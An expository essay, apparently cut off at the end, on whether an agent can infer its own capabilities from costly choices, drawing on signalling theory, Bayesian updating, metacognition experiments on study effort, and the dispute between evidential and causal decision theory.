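# How an agent can infer its own capabilities from the costs of its own actions

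## How a costly choice can tell an agent something about itself

In philosophy, an agent is anything that makes choices. Agents often know what they have done better than what they are able to do, so they can use their own actions as evidence of their abilities. A woman who notices that she spends freely may conclude that she has money, and a climber who strains on an easy route may conclude that he is weak. No settled literature is devoted to whether such conclusions are sound, or whether they may guide a choice the agent has not yet made. Philosophers of decision, economists who model signalling, and psychologists have each worked on parts of the question, mostly with other examples in mind.

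In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, the philosopher Melissa Fusco describes someone who does not know how wealthy she is. If she learns that she has a Rolex and not a Timex, she has good evidence that she is rich, since typically only rich people buy Rolexes. But if she buys a Rolex, she becomes poorer, since it costs much more than a Timex. The same watch seems to count both for and against her being rich. Fusco's paper is about deterministic laws and uses the watch only as a passing illustration, but the example is also a good puzzle about self-knowledge.

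The example is puzzling partly because it combines three questions. The first is what the woman should believe about her wealth after she buys the watch. The second is what she should imagine when she considers buying it. She could picture herself as rich, because rich women are the ones who buy it, or she could assume only that she would have its price less than she has now, however much that is. The third is whether she should buy the watch to get evidence that she is rich. Someone can think that the purchase would be excellent evidence of wealth and also that buying a watch to get that evidence is foolish.

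### Capability and cost

Capability means what an agent can bring about through its resources, skill or position. Resources are things the agent can use up, such as money, energy or stored food. Skill is what it can do with a given amount of resources. Position is its standing relative to other agents and its access to the means of influencing events. For example, an official with a modest salary and no special talent may still be able to reallocate a large budget with a signature.

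The distinction between resources and skills matters because using a resource leaves less of it, while a skill normally survives use and often improves with it. A pianist who gets through a hard sonata is not a worse pianist afterwards. The downward effect in the watch example therefore applies to resources and mostly disappears when the capability is a skill.

The cost of an action is the resources or effort it uses, or the alternatives given up to take it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), a founding paper in the economics of signalling, counts time and "psychic" costs as well as money. For mental work, *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) distinguishes the direct cost, which is the energy that firing neurons consume, from the opportunity cost, which arises because attention given to one task is not available for another.

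An agent learns about these costs in different ways. Money spent usually leaves a record. The agent feels effort, but that feeling may be a poor gauge of the energy it used. Forgone alternatives leave no trace, and their value depends on what else the agent could have done. An evening of unpaid work costs a sought-after lawyer more in lost fees than it costs a lawyer with no clients. To estimate her lost fees, the lawyer must already know something about her own capability, so she cannot treat the estimate as independent evidence of it.

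### Bayes' rule

Two more terms are needed. A type is a fixed fact about the agent, such as rich or poor, strong or weak, that it may not know. A signal is an action that some types are more likely to take than others, and so is evidence of type. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Start with the probability of the type before seeing the act, multiply by how likely that type was to act this way, and divide by how likely the act was overall:

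P(type | act) = P(act | type) × P(type) / P(act)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), where the upright bar means "given". Fusco notes that this formula has no value when P(A) is zero. An agent that is certain it will never perform an act therefore cannot use the formula to work out what performing the act would show.

The step from probabilities to belief requires a separate principle, conditionalization. An agent that learns exactly E should adopt its old probabilities given E as its new ones. "Exactly" means that E must include everything the agent learned. A woman who learns that she owns a Rolex and that she inherited it should therefore condition on both facts, and the second makes the first much weaker evidence.

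Cost is not a term in the rule, so it can make an act informative only by making some types less likely to perform it than others. An expensive act is no evidence about wealth if rich and poor people are equally likely to perform it. If only rich people perform an act, it is strong evidence of wealth even when the act is cheap.

### Signalling between two parties

Economists and biologists have worked out when one party's costly choice reveals something about that party to an observer. In Spence's model, an employer can observe an applicant's schooling before hiring, but not their productivity. Applicants in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and those in Group II are worth 2, regardless of schooling. Getting y units of schooling costs a member of Group I y, in money and trouble, but costs a member of Group II only y/2.

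Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Everyone will choose either zero or y*, because any other amount adds cost without raising pay. Group I chooses zero if 1 > 2 − y*, and Group II chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At y* = 1.5, for example, a Group I applicant would net 0.5 with schooling and 1 without it, while a Group II applicant would net 1.25 with schooling and 1 without it. The two groups therefore choose differently, the employer's expectations prove correct, and the pattern persists. A stable pattern in which types act differently is called a separating equilibrium, and one in which they all act alike is called a pooling equilibrium.

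If schooling cost both groups the same, every applicant would face the same trade-off and make the same choice, so the employer could no longer learn anything from schooling. Spence therefore required signalling costs to fall as productive capability rises. He added that they may fall with one kind of capability but not another, so a credential can be informative for some jobs and useless for others.

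An agent in this model can't measure its productivity by the amount of schooling it buys, because any y* between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants equally well, and the amount the productive group buys depends on what employers happen to expect. Sorting can also leave both groups worse off. If half the applicants belong to each group and nobody buys schooling, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5, which is more than either group keeps, net of schooling costs, in any of these separating equilibria. An applicant also doesn't have to think of herself as signalling. She buys schooling because it pays, and the purchase reveals which group she belongs to whether or not she intends it to.

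The parallel idea in biology is the handicap principle. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, asked why peahens should prefer males with tails that make them conspicuous to predators and slow to escape. He answered that the tail is a test only the best males survive, so a female who prefers long tails gets a mate of proven quality. He gave a similar explanation for kittiwakes, gulls that fight ferociously for nest sites in the middle of the colony while well-protected sites elsewhere stand empty. The birds that win central sites breed more successfully, and on his reading, holding such a site is evidence of strength. Zahavi offered these cases as possibilities, not proof. He put the idea more boldly in a later book, which Penn and Számadó (2019) quote in *The Handicap Principle*: "by wasting one provides conclusively that one has enough assets to waste and more".

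That sentence is very close to the inference an agent might draw about itself, but it is too strong. Waste proves that the agent had what it wasted, but it proves that something is left only if agents with nothing to spare would have held back. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, supplied the missing condition in a mathematical model of males who choose how much to advertise and females who judge them by it. The signal fails if advertising costs good and bad males the same. In the simplest version of the model, a little more advertising must cost a better male less fitness than it costs a worse one. Each male then advertises just enough that a slightly worse male would not benefit from copying him. In Grafen's worked example, lowering the quality of the very worst males makes all the others advertise more, including the best, so a male's level of advertising depends partly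 on the quality of the males below him.

Grafen thought his model vindicated Zahavi, but Penn and Számadó disagree and reject the handicap principle altogether. They consider Zahavi's reasoning circular because he explains costly signals by their reliability and reliable signals by their cost, and they think the males in Grafen's model invest efficiently and waste nothing. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) add a general proof in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They split the signaller's trade-off into its cost at the honest equilibrium and how that cost would change if the signaller asked for more or less. Honesty restricts only how the cost would change. The equilibrium cost itself can be anything, including zero, or even negative, where the signal benefits its sender whatever the receiver does. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent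 trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, attribute honesty to the potential cost of cheating.

A small change to Spence's numbers shows the same thing. Suppose schooling is free for Group II but costs Group I the same as before. With y* at 1.5, the groups still separate, and the people who send the signal pay nothing for it. The critics seem right on this point, but the requirement that Spence and Grafen share still holds, because it concerns a difference between types. None of these authors applies this to an agent's view of itself. If we do, the agent should look at whether a less capable agent would have found the same act not worth doing, rather than at how much the act cost.

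Even when a costly choice clearly separates two types of agent, the types may differ in something other than capability. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain that types can separate because the same benefit costs them different amounts, or because they expect different benefits at the same cost. A long, careful apology can show that the writer finds apologies easy to write, or that the friendship matters to her. An agent that infers its ability from its own costly choices therefore has to rule out that it simply wanted the result more than others would have. Wojtowicz and DeDeo are mainly concerned that AI tools disrupt these inferences. If software makes a task as easy for people who used to struggle with it as for people who didn't, doing the task no longer separates the two groups, but some of the signal remains if the software halves the cost for both.

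### Two ways of supposing an act

Everything so far concerns acts that someone has already observed. An agent that is still deciding has to suppose an act, and there is more than one way to do it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the issue is how to interpret the probability of a state if one performs an act. Write A for an act, S for a possible state of the world, and V(A & S) for the value of doing A when S holds. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news. It scores an act by

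EEU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A & S)

where Σ means adding up over all the states. Armendt gives essentially this formula as the one in Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act expected to cause the best results, and it scores an act by

CEU(A) = Σ P_A(S) × V(A & S)

Both use the same values and differ only in their probabilities. P(S | A) comes from conditioning, which treats the act as something the agent learns. P_A(S) comes from imaging, which treats the act as something the agent brings about and moves probability only to reflect what the act would cause. Philosophers have proposed several formal accounts of imaging, and Fusco considers it an open question whether they all agree. She relies only on the feature that P_A(S) equals P(S) if the agent is certain that the state does not depend causally on the act.

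That feature clears up an ambiguity in the watch example. If "rich" means rich after paying, then buying the watch affects it, and imaging lowers its probability, as Fusco says. If "rich" means rich when she walks into the shop, it is a type in the sense above, and buying the watch cannot change it. Imaging then leaves its probability unchanged, while conditioning raises it. EDT and CDT disagree about whether that higher probability gives the woman any reason to buy.

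### How an agent can fail to know its own capability

Spence's applicants respond to their own costs, but signalling does not require them to know their own ability. Számadó and colleagues point out that a male bird need not "know" his own quality for his display to reveal it, so long as the display depends on his condition. The same may be true of an agent that deliberates. If its habits and impulses respond to its wealth or strength, its choices can reveal facts about itself that it is not conscious of, and it can learn from them as an outside observer would. An agent is self-signalling when it chooses an act partly for what the choice would reveal about it.

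A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. An agent can know all the facts about what the world is like and still lack this kind of knowledge. For example, a woman with amnesia could read a full and accurate biography of the richest person in town without knowing that the fortune is hers.

An agent can also be unsure of its own resources or abilities for more ordinary reasons. It may have no access to its own accounts. The beneficiary of a family trust, for example, can go years without seeing a balance and learn about the money only from which of her requests the trustees approve. An agent may also remember badly. A man who finds an old receipt in his coat knows what he paid, but may not know whether the sum was trivial to him or most of his savings. And some abilities have left no record because the agent has never used them. A strong swimmer who has only ever crossed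 the local pool does not know whether she could cross the bay.

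## What spending and effort show about ability

A large cost can be evidence for or against ability, depending on how it arose. A woman who spends freely can correctly infer that she is wealthy, because she could have kept her money, and people who have little usually do. A climber who strains on an easy route can correctly infer that he lacks skill, because he was set on reaching the top, and a better climber would have needed less effort to get there.

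### Spending by choice and straining for a result

Suppose that one person in five is rich, and that the rich buy a Rolex with probability 0.5 and the poor with probability 0.01. Among 1,000 people, 100 of the 200 rich buy the watch, and so do 8 of the 800 poor. If a woman who knows nothing else about her wealth learns that she bought the watch, she is one of 108 buyers, 100 of whom are rich, so her probability of being rich should rise from 0.20 to 0.93. If she learns that she didn't buy it, she is one of 892 non-buyers, 100 of whom are rich, so her probability should fall to 0.11. She learns much less from not buying than from buying, because half of the rich don't buy either.

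Suppose a translator has to finish a document and thinks she is equally likely to be strong or weak at the work. A strong translator has a 0.2 probability of needing more than ten hours, and a weak one has a 0.7 probability. If she needs more than ten hours, her probability of being strong falls from 0.50 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.22. If she finishes within ten, it rises to about 0.73.

Both women use Bayes' rule in the same way. They reach different conclusions because a rich person is fifty times as likely as a poor one to buy the watch, while a strong translator is less than a third as likely as a weak one to need more than ten hours. The same effort can also be evidence of greater capability in one respect and less in another. If the translator spent twelve hours on the document as an unpaid favour, those hours suggest both that she has time to spare and that she is slow.

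### Means before the act and means left after it

The probability that the woman was rich before she bought the watch is 0.93, but what she can do next depends on what she has left. Suppose that the rich have 100,000, the poor have 12,000, and the watch costs 10,000. Before she learns that she bought it, her best estimate of her wealth is the average, 29,600. Afterwards, she should estimate that she had about 93,500 before paying and has about 83,500 now. The purchase made her 10,000 poorer, but learning about it gives her good reason to think she has far more than she previously thought.

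She can think so only because the purchase is such strong evidence that she is rich. If the poor were as likely to buy as the rich, she should now expect to have only 19,600. With these amounts, her estimate is higher after the purchase than before only if the rich are more than about 1.8 times as likely to buy as the poor.

An average can also mislead her about particular actions, because the same purchase can raise her probability of being able to pay a large bill and slightly lower it for a small one. Before buying, she could have paid a bill of 5,000 whichever type she was. After buying, she can pay it only if she was rich, so her probability of being able to pay falls from 1 to 0.93. For a bill of 50,000, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.93.

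Something similar happens when animals use energy in a display. Thomson's gazelles leap and twist in the air when wild dogs are near, although they may soon need that energy to run. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite field observations in which the dogs preferred to chase gazelles that leapt less often, and gazelles that leapt more intensively were more likely to escape. The gazelles that leapt more seem to have been in better condition, even after the energy they used.

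### What the agent has to know

An agent can know exactly how much it spent and still learn nothing about its abilities. For example, a traveller might spend 4,000 in a currency she has never seen. To infer anything about her wealth from this, she has to know how large a sum 4,000 is for rich people and for poor people in that country. She doesn't need to know what share of her own money it was, and if she did know, she could calculate her wealth without the inference. She can't even be sure the 4,000 was hers, since she may have borrowed it.

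Human attention, unlike money, is in essentially fixed supply. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that each person has one brain, with limits on working memory and mental control that nobody can raise, and they use this to explain why mental work can serve as a signal to other people. But if people differ little in how much attention they have, a person judging herself can't conclude from an afternoon of hard thinking that she has an unusually large amount of it. The afternoon can still show that she is slow at the task, or that she cares about it.

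The agent also needs to estimate how often less capable agents spend the same money or effort, and small errors in this estimate can change the result a lot. If the poor buy the watch with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01, buying it raises the woman's probability of being rich to 0.71 instead of 0.93. If they buy it with probability 0.25, her probability of being rich is 0.33. Most people could not say whether the true rate is closer to 0.01 or 0.05, so she should not put much trust in the second decimal place of her result, and perhaps not in the first either.

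### Telling ability from desire

A weak agent that wants something badly may spend as much on it as a strong one. Suppose that one in ten people, rich and poor alike, collects watches, and that poor collectors save up and buy a Rolex with probability 0.5, the same as the rich. Other poor people still buy one with probability 0.01. Buying the watch now raises the probability of being rich only to 0.68. It also raises the probability of being a collector from 0.10 to 0.34, because some of the buyers are poor collectors.

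The woman's conclusion should depend on what she knows about her tastes. She can return to 0.93 if she knows that she doesn't care about watches, but she should stay at 0.20 if she knows that she is a collector, because the purchase is then no evidence about her wealth. An agent often has better evidence about its own desires than an observer has, which helps it interpret its own behaviour. But that evidence has to be independent of the behaviour. If her only reason for believing that she loves watches is that she has just bought one, she can't use that belief to correct what she infers from the purchase.

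Effort also depends on how much a person wants the result, which makes it harder to infer ability from effort. A weak translator may take twelve hours to produce an acceptable text, while a strong one who loves the book produces one in four hours and spends another eight improving it. Comparing their ability requires counting only the hours each needed to reach the same standard. Some people deliberately hold back effort so that they can attribute a failure to that rather than to low ability, and their short hours are not evidence of skill.

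An agent can avoid much of this problem by looking at what it achieved. Besides costly signals, Wojtowicz and DeDeo discuss proofs of knowledge, an idea from cryptography in which one party convinces another that it has some knowledge or ability by doing things that would be nearly impossible without it. The procedure must always pass a party that has the ability and have only a tiny chance of passing one that lacks it. Their examples involve two parties, but an agent can test itself in the same way. Someone who can't read Greek won't translate a page of it correctly however much she wants to, so a correct translation is evidence of ability. The translator does have to be sure that she had no help and didn't already know the passage in English.

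### When the most able spend least

More capable agents are not always more likely to make a voluntary outlay, as they were in the cases so far. Economists call it countersignalling when agents at the top of a scale spend less on proving their position than agents in the middle. For example, people with new money may buy conspicuous luxuries while people with old money dress plainly. In the standard explanation, observers already have rough information about everyone, which is good enough to tell the top from the bottom but not to tell the middle from either. Those in the middle spend to avoid being taken for the bottom. Those at the top run little risk of that, and if they spent, observers might take them for the middle.

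Suppose that a third of people are poor, a third are comfortable and a third are very rich, and that they buy some showy item with probabilities 0.05, 0.8 and 0.2. If a person learns that she bought the item, she can almost rule out being poor, but she should also lower her probability of being very rich from 0.33 to 0.19. If she learns that she did not buy it, her probability should be 0.41 for being very rich and 0.49 for being poor, so she needs other evidence to tell which she is. For example, suppose strangers lend money without security to nine in ten of the very rich, half of the comfortable and one in ten of the poor. If they also lend to her, her probability of being very rich rises from 0.41 to 0.79.

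The theory concerns what observers conclude, so applying it to what an agent concludes about itself takes a further step. A woman who doesn't know she is very rich can't be dressing plainly because she knows that others are aware of her wealth. But she may have grown up among people who did know, and picked up their habits without learning the reason for them. Her plain clothes would then be evidence of great wealth, and she would misread them if she assumed that richer people always spend more.

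### Experiments on study effort and confidence

In *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006) tested how people interpret their own effort when they learn. They distinguished data-driven effort, which the material demands, from goal-driven effort, which a person chooses to invest. They expected confidence to fall as data-driven effort rose, and to rise with goal-driven effort. In most of their experiments, students at the University of Haifa studied pairs of Hebrew words for as long as they liked. After each pair, the students estimated their chance of later recalling the second word when shown the first.

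In the first experiment, 20 students studied 60 pairs. The researchers divided each student's pairs into those studied quickly (4.8 seconds on average) and those studied slowly (10.7 seconds). The students gave themselves a 68% chance of recalling the quick pairs and a 44% chance of recalling the slow ones. About four months later they recalled 11% of the quick pairs and 4% of the slow ones, so they had been far too optimistic about both but right that they were more likely to recall the quick ones.

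The students may simply have seen which pairs were hard, which made them both study longer and feel less confident. The researchers admit that this is difficult to rule out, though a correlation of −0.24 between study time and confidence remained after they adjusted for other students' ratings of how hard the pairs were. In a second experiment, they matched each student who chose her own study times with another who saw every pair for the first student's average time. The students who chose their own times spent 7.0 seconds on hard pairs and 3.8 seconds on easy ones, but the gap in recall between easy and hard pairs was about the same in both groups. The extra study time seems to have resulted from the difficulty of the pairs and done little to reduce it.

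To study the effect of effort that people choose to spend, Koriat and colleagues offered 16 students one point for recalling some pairs and three points for others. The students spent 4.2 seconds on the three-point pairs and 3.5 seconds on the one-point pairs, and were more confident about the three-point pairs (66.9% versus 63.0%). Among pairs worth the same number of points, they were less confident about the ones that had taken them longer. In the first round of study, confidence rose by about 5 percentage points for each extra second they spent because of the higher reward, and fell by 7 or 8 percentage points for each extra second they needed because a pair was harder to learn.

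The relation reversed under time pressure. In another experiment, the researchers led students to believe that they had 15 minutes to learn 40 sets of words, too many to get through. Students who earned the same reward for every set spent longer on the easy sets than on the hard ones, presumably because they gave up early on sets that looked hopeless. They gave themselves a 50% chance of recalling the sets they had studied longest and a 27% chance for the others, and actually recalled 31% and 14%. Longer study was a sign of better recall here because the students had chosen where to spend their time after a first look at the material.

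The same pattern appeared outside memory tasks, when 46 students solved puzzles made of figures. Raising the reward from one point to five increased their average time from 34.8 to 38.7 seconds and their confidence from 67.0% to 69.9%. But at each reward level, they were more confident in quick answers than in slow ones, by 73% to 61% for one-point puzzles and 77% to 63% for five-point puzzles.

The students were less good at judging what their chosen effort had achieved. They recalled 68.7% of the three-point pairs and 68.8% of the one-point pairs, so the extra study raised their confidence but not their recall. On the puzzles, the higher reward raised the share of correct answers only from 40.7% to 43.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A later paper, *The Effects of Goal-Driven and Data-Driven Regulation on Metacognitive Monitoring During Learning* (Koriat, Ackerman and colleagues,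 2014), mentions unpublished experiments in which rewards did generally improve recall, so the lack of improvement here may not be typical. Demanded effort could mislead the students too. On one kind of puzzle, they chose the right answer out of four only 24.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Slow answers were no more likely to be wrong than quick ones, yet the students trusted them less.

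These results match the translator's case better than the case of the watch. When a word pair requires a lot of time, the student takes this as evidence that the pair was already difficult. When she chooses to spend longer on a three-point pair, she is confident because she expects the extra study to help her remember it. The woman with the watch, by contrast, doesn't think that buying it made her rich. The experiments show that people distinguish effort they choose from effort a task requires, but they do not show that people take voluntary spending as evidence of large resources.

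### The same effort under two descriptions

If people interpret their effort according to its source, changing what they think the source is should change their confidence. Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014), in *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, tested this with 42 students and 60 unrelated word pairs. After each pair, they asked half of the students how much study the pair had required, and the other half how much study they had chosen to invest. Both groups spent about 15 seconds on a pair. The correlation between rated effort and confidence was −0.71 among students who rated required effort and +0.26 among those who rated chosen effort. The correlations between rated effort and actual recall differed similarly between the groups, so the ratings reflected real differences between the pairs as well as changing how the students felt about them.

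The question might have changed how the students studied, so the researchers showed 56 other students a video of a woman called Ella studying word pairs, cut at random so that she appeared to spend either 5 or 10 seconds on each. Students who rated how much effort a pair had demanded from Ella gave her a 66% chance of recalling the 5-second pairs and 59% for the 10-second pairs. Students who rated how much effort she had chosen to invest gave her 56% for the 5-second pairs and 60% for the 10-second pairs, although that rise was too small to be sure of. The viewers drew different conclusions from the same behaviour depending on the question.

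Koriat and colleagues also describe an earlier study that used only learners' facial expressions. Frowning in concentration made students less confident about what they had studied. But when the researchers told students to frown only at the items they wanted to concentrate on, frowning made them more confident.

People seem to do this sorting without being able to explain it. At the end of the experiment with 42 students, the researchers asked whether longer study went with better or worse recall. Of the 34 who answered, 16 said better, 16 said worse and two said it made no difference. The ability also takes time to develop. Koriat and colleagues found that ninth graders and university students were more confident after chosen effort and less confident after demanded effort within the same task. Fifth and sixth graders showed each effect separately, but showed both in one task only when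 a procedure helped them separate the two sources of effort.

All of these students were judging their chances on a particular item. An agent that wants to know its type has to infer a general fact about itself from the items it found hard. Koriat and colleagues review some older experiments in which people did something closer to this, and did it badly. People who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour afterwards rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall only 6. Similarly, people who had to recall 12 childhood events rated their childhood memory as poorer than people who had to recall 4. Nearly everyone finds 12 examples harder to produce than 6, so the added strain came from the task, but the participants seem to have taken it as evidence about themselves. In the earlier example, this would be like comparing the hours they spent on a long document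 with the hours that a short one takes.

### Later tests of the distinction

The separation of required from chosen effort has held up outside word lists, though not everywhere. In Van Kessel, Ashburner and Risko (2023), *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, 182 people watched an 11-minute statistics lecture and then took a 12-question test. They rated how much effort the lecture had required and how much they had chosen to put in. The researchers related each rating to confidence while holding the other constant. People who said the lecture had required more effort were less confident in their performance, both before and after the test, while those who said they had put in more effort were more confident.

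Van Kessel and colleagues also doubt that people divide a fixed amount of effort into two parts, as Koriat's account suggests. If they did, a higher rating for one part would mean a lower rating for the other. People may instead judge the two separately and choose to put in about as much effort as they think the task requires. The paper also describes a meta-analysis of many studies, in which more effort generally went with less confidence. This relation was weaker when people chose the effort, but it did not reliably reverse. An agent should therefore not expect its confidence to rise just because it chose to work hard.

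A conference abstract from April 2026, *Task-Dependent Effects of Effort Framing*, reports a partial failure to replicate. Asking people about chosen rather than required effort changed the relation between effort and confidence in memorisation tasks but not in educational ones. In the educational tasks, it led people to report more effort, study for less time and perform better.

Effort can also mislead people when they compare study methods. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, had learners try two methods, such as testing themselves and rereading, and then choose one for future use. Learners who found a method more effortful thought it taught them less and were less likely to choose it. Yet in the study that measured long-term memory, learners who chose the more effortful method remembered more. Effort is a fair guide to which of two word pairs is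 harder if the learner studies both in the same way. If she switches methods, the extra effort may come from using a more effective method rather than from being a poor learner.

Researchers have recently looked for a similar relation in language models, which write out their reasoning in tokens (words or parts of words). *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested how well the length of a model's output separates correct from incorrect answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight models scored between 0.84 and 0.93 on one set of mathematics problems, but length was the signal that transferred worst to other kinds of problem. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) sampled 16 chains of reasoning from one small model for each of 500 problems. Ranking the chains by length worked at least as well as a popular score based on the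 model's confidence in its tokens, and the score carried no information about correctness once the researchers accounted for length. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the lengths of correct and incorrect answers still overlap a good deal. Length is therefore a weak guide to whether any single answer is correct. In all three papers the researchers measure the length, and none tests whether a model uses the length of its own output to judge how likely it is to be right.

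## Choosing a costly act for the news it brings

So far the woman has learned about the watch after buying it. Suppose instead that she is in the shop and hasn't decided whether to buy it. Rich people have 1,000,000, poor people have 10,000, and the watch costs 5,000. She doesn't know whether she is rich or poor. She has no interest in watches and can't resell this one, so she cares only about how much money she ends up with. As before, one person in five is rich. The rich buy the watch with probability 0.5, and the poor with probability 0.01.

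### EDT and CDT in the shop

EDT evaluates each option using the probability that she is rich given that she takes it. For buying, that probability is 0.926, so buying is worth 0.926 × 995,000 + 0.074 × 5,000, or about 921,700. For not buying, it is 0.112, so not buying is worth 0.112 × 1,000,000 + 0.888 × 10,000, or about 121,000. EDT therefore recommends buying. This is a naive use of EDT because it applies the general public's purchase rates to her without checking whether they fit.

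CDT uses 0.2 for both options, because buying can't change how much she had when she walked in. Buying is worth 0.2 × 995,000 + 0.8 × 5,000 = 203,000, and not buying is worth 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 0.8 × 10,000 = 208,000, so CDT recommends keeping the money.

| | Money left if rich | Money left if poor | Value under naive EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the watch | 995,000 | 5,000 | about 921,700 | 203,000 |
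| Don't buy it | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 121,000 | 208,000 |

Buying leaves her 5,000 worse off whether she is rich or poor. EDT favours it by about 800,000 only because she is much more likely to be rich given that she buys. A rich person has 990,000 more than a poor one, so EDT recommends buying whenever her probability of being rich is higher given that she buys than given that she doesn't by at least 5,000 / 990,000, or about half a percentage point.

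### Managing the news

The philosopher David Lewis, who helped develop CDT, objected that theories like EDT commend "an irrational policy of managing the news". If the woman in the shop followed EDT, she would be doing this by paying 5,000 for good news about something she can't control.

Lewis had in mind Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An open box contains 1,000 dollars, and a closed box contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A skilled predictor put the million in the closed box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If he is right nine times in ten, EDT values taking the closed box alone at 900,000 dollars and taking both at 101,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds 1,000 dollars either way. Buying the watch is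 like leaving the 1,000 dollars behind, since each act has a guaranteed cost and is evidence of a fortune it does not cause.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) argues that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it. Philosophers still disagree about the correct choice in that problem, and under some theories an agent should take one box for reasons that have nothing to do with news. Under functional decision theory, for example, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different output. A predictor who had modelled the procedure would then have made a different prediction, so the procedure influences what is in the box. The watch case is better for Lewis because the woman's decision procedure didn't make her rich or poor, so functional decision theory also seems to favour keeping the money.

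In a case devised by Isaacs and Levinstein, kidnappers have flipped a fair coin to decide whether to release John unharmed (heads) or torture him (tails). In each of two rounds, they show him a red or green light. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay a dollar to make sure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

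If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light is nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so his probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, he may have paid for the red light he sees, so it is weaker evidence of tails. After tails, a payer sees red with probability 0.9 in the first round and 0.99 in the second, an average of 0.945. After heads, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.19, an average of 0.145. His probability of torture is then 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145), or about 0.867. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, provided he cares much more about torture than about a dollar. But paying doesn't affect the coin, and the kidnappers torture payers as often as everyone else. A payer's probability of torture after a red light is lower only because payers see more red lights.

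The calculation depends on an assumption about what John learns when he sees red. Some philosophers hold that he learns only that he sees red at least once, and on that view his probability of torture is the same whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. The figure of 0.867 comes from this version, and they argue that all the major views of such evidence agree on it.

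They compare John to someone who gets warnings from a company that predicts migraines. For an extra fee, the company will send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less worrying. EDT doesn't recommend paying the fee in advance, because it doesn't prevent migraines. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid it. John pays now because paying now is evidence that he paid before.

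### How evidentialists reply

Evidentialists can answer that, to judge how well an act would turn out, an agent should look only at the possible worlds in which it performs the act. In the worlds where the woman buys the watch, she is probably rich. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that EDT doesn't look obviously irrational when put this way.

Isaacs and Levinstein also discuss a reply by Arif Ahmed, one of EDT's main defenders. Ahmed thinks the charge of behaving like an ostrich should apply only to agents who would manipulate their own beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. A poor woman could take a pill that made her feel rich as easily as a rich woman could, so taking it would be no evidence of wealth, and EDT uses the probabilities she has before she takes it. Ahmed's reply does show that an agent who follows EDT respects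 evidence in a way that a wishful thinker doesn't. But Isaacs and Levinstein's objection is that John wastes his dollar, and they accept any description of his behaviour that makes this clear.

Another way out is to require ratifiability, which means that an agent may choose an act only if it would still prefer that act once it was sure of choosing it. If the woman becomes certain that she will buy the watch and takes this as evidence of her wealth, she already has the good news and would prefer to keep the 5,000, so buying is not ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein think that this requirement would probably change EDT's advice to John too, but they are sceptical of it because in some problems it forbids every option. *Egan and Agents* proposes a related amendment to EDT, in which the agent checks its reasoning by holding fixed, as a hypothesis, any feature that is correlated with the act but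 doesn't causally depend on it. Whichever level of wealth the woman holds fixed, buying costs her 5,000 and brings her nothing, so the check would show her that EDT's advice is misleading.

Evidentialists also point to results. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million, unlike people who take both. Buyers of the watch end up with 921,700 on average, and non-buyers with 121,000. But buyers end up richer because they started richer. Among the rich, non-buyers end up with more than buyers, and the same is true among the poor. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes success due to one's opportunities from success due to one's decisions, and the buyers' success is due to their opportunities.

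The argument from results favours CDT in the watch case. Suppose 1,000 people who don't know their own wealth all follow EDT, and another 1,000 all follow CDT. Unless a person's wealth influences which theory she follows, each group contains about 200 rich people. The EDT followers all buy the watch and end up with 203,000 on average, while the CDT followers end up with 208,000. EDT followers do better in Newcomb's problem because a predictor rewards them for how they choose, but nobody rewards them for this in the watch case. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that such comparisons show much, since for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average. He also describes a case with successive choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

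### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists have tried to show that EDT, properly applied, doesn't recommend such purchases at all. The best-known attempt is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed in the early 1980s. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out its steps for Newcomb's problem. For the watch, they would be:

1. Wealth affects whether a rational person buys the watch only by affecting her beliefs and desires.
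2. The woman believes that this is true of her.
3. When she chooses, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Given what she knows about them, buying the watch is therefore no further evidence that she is rich.

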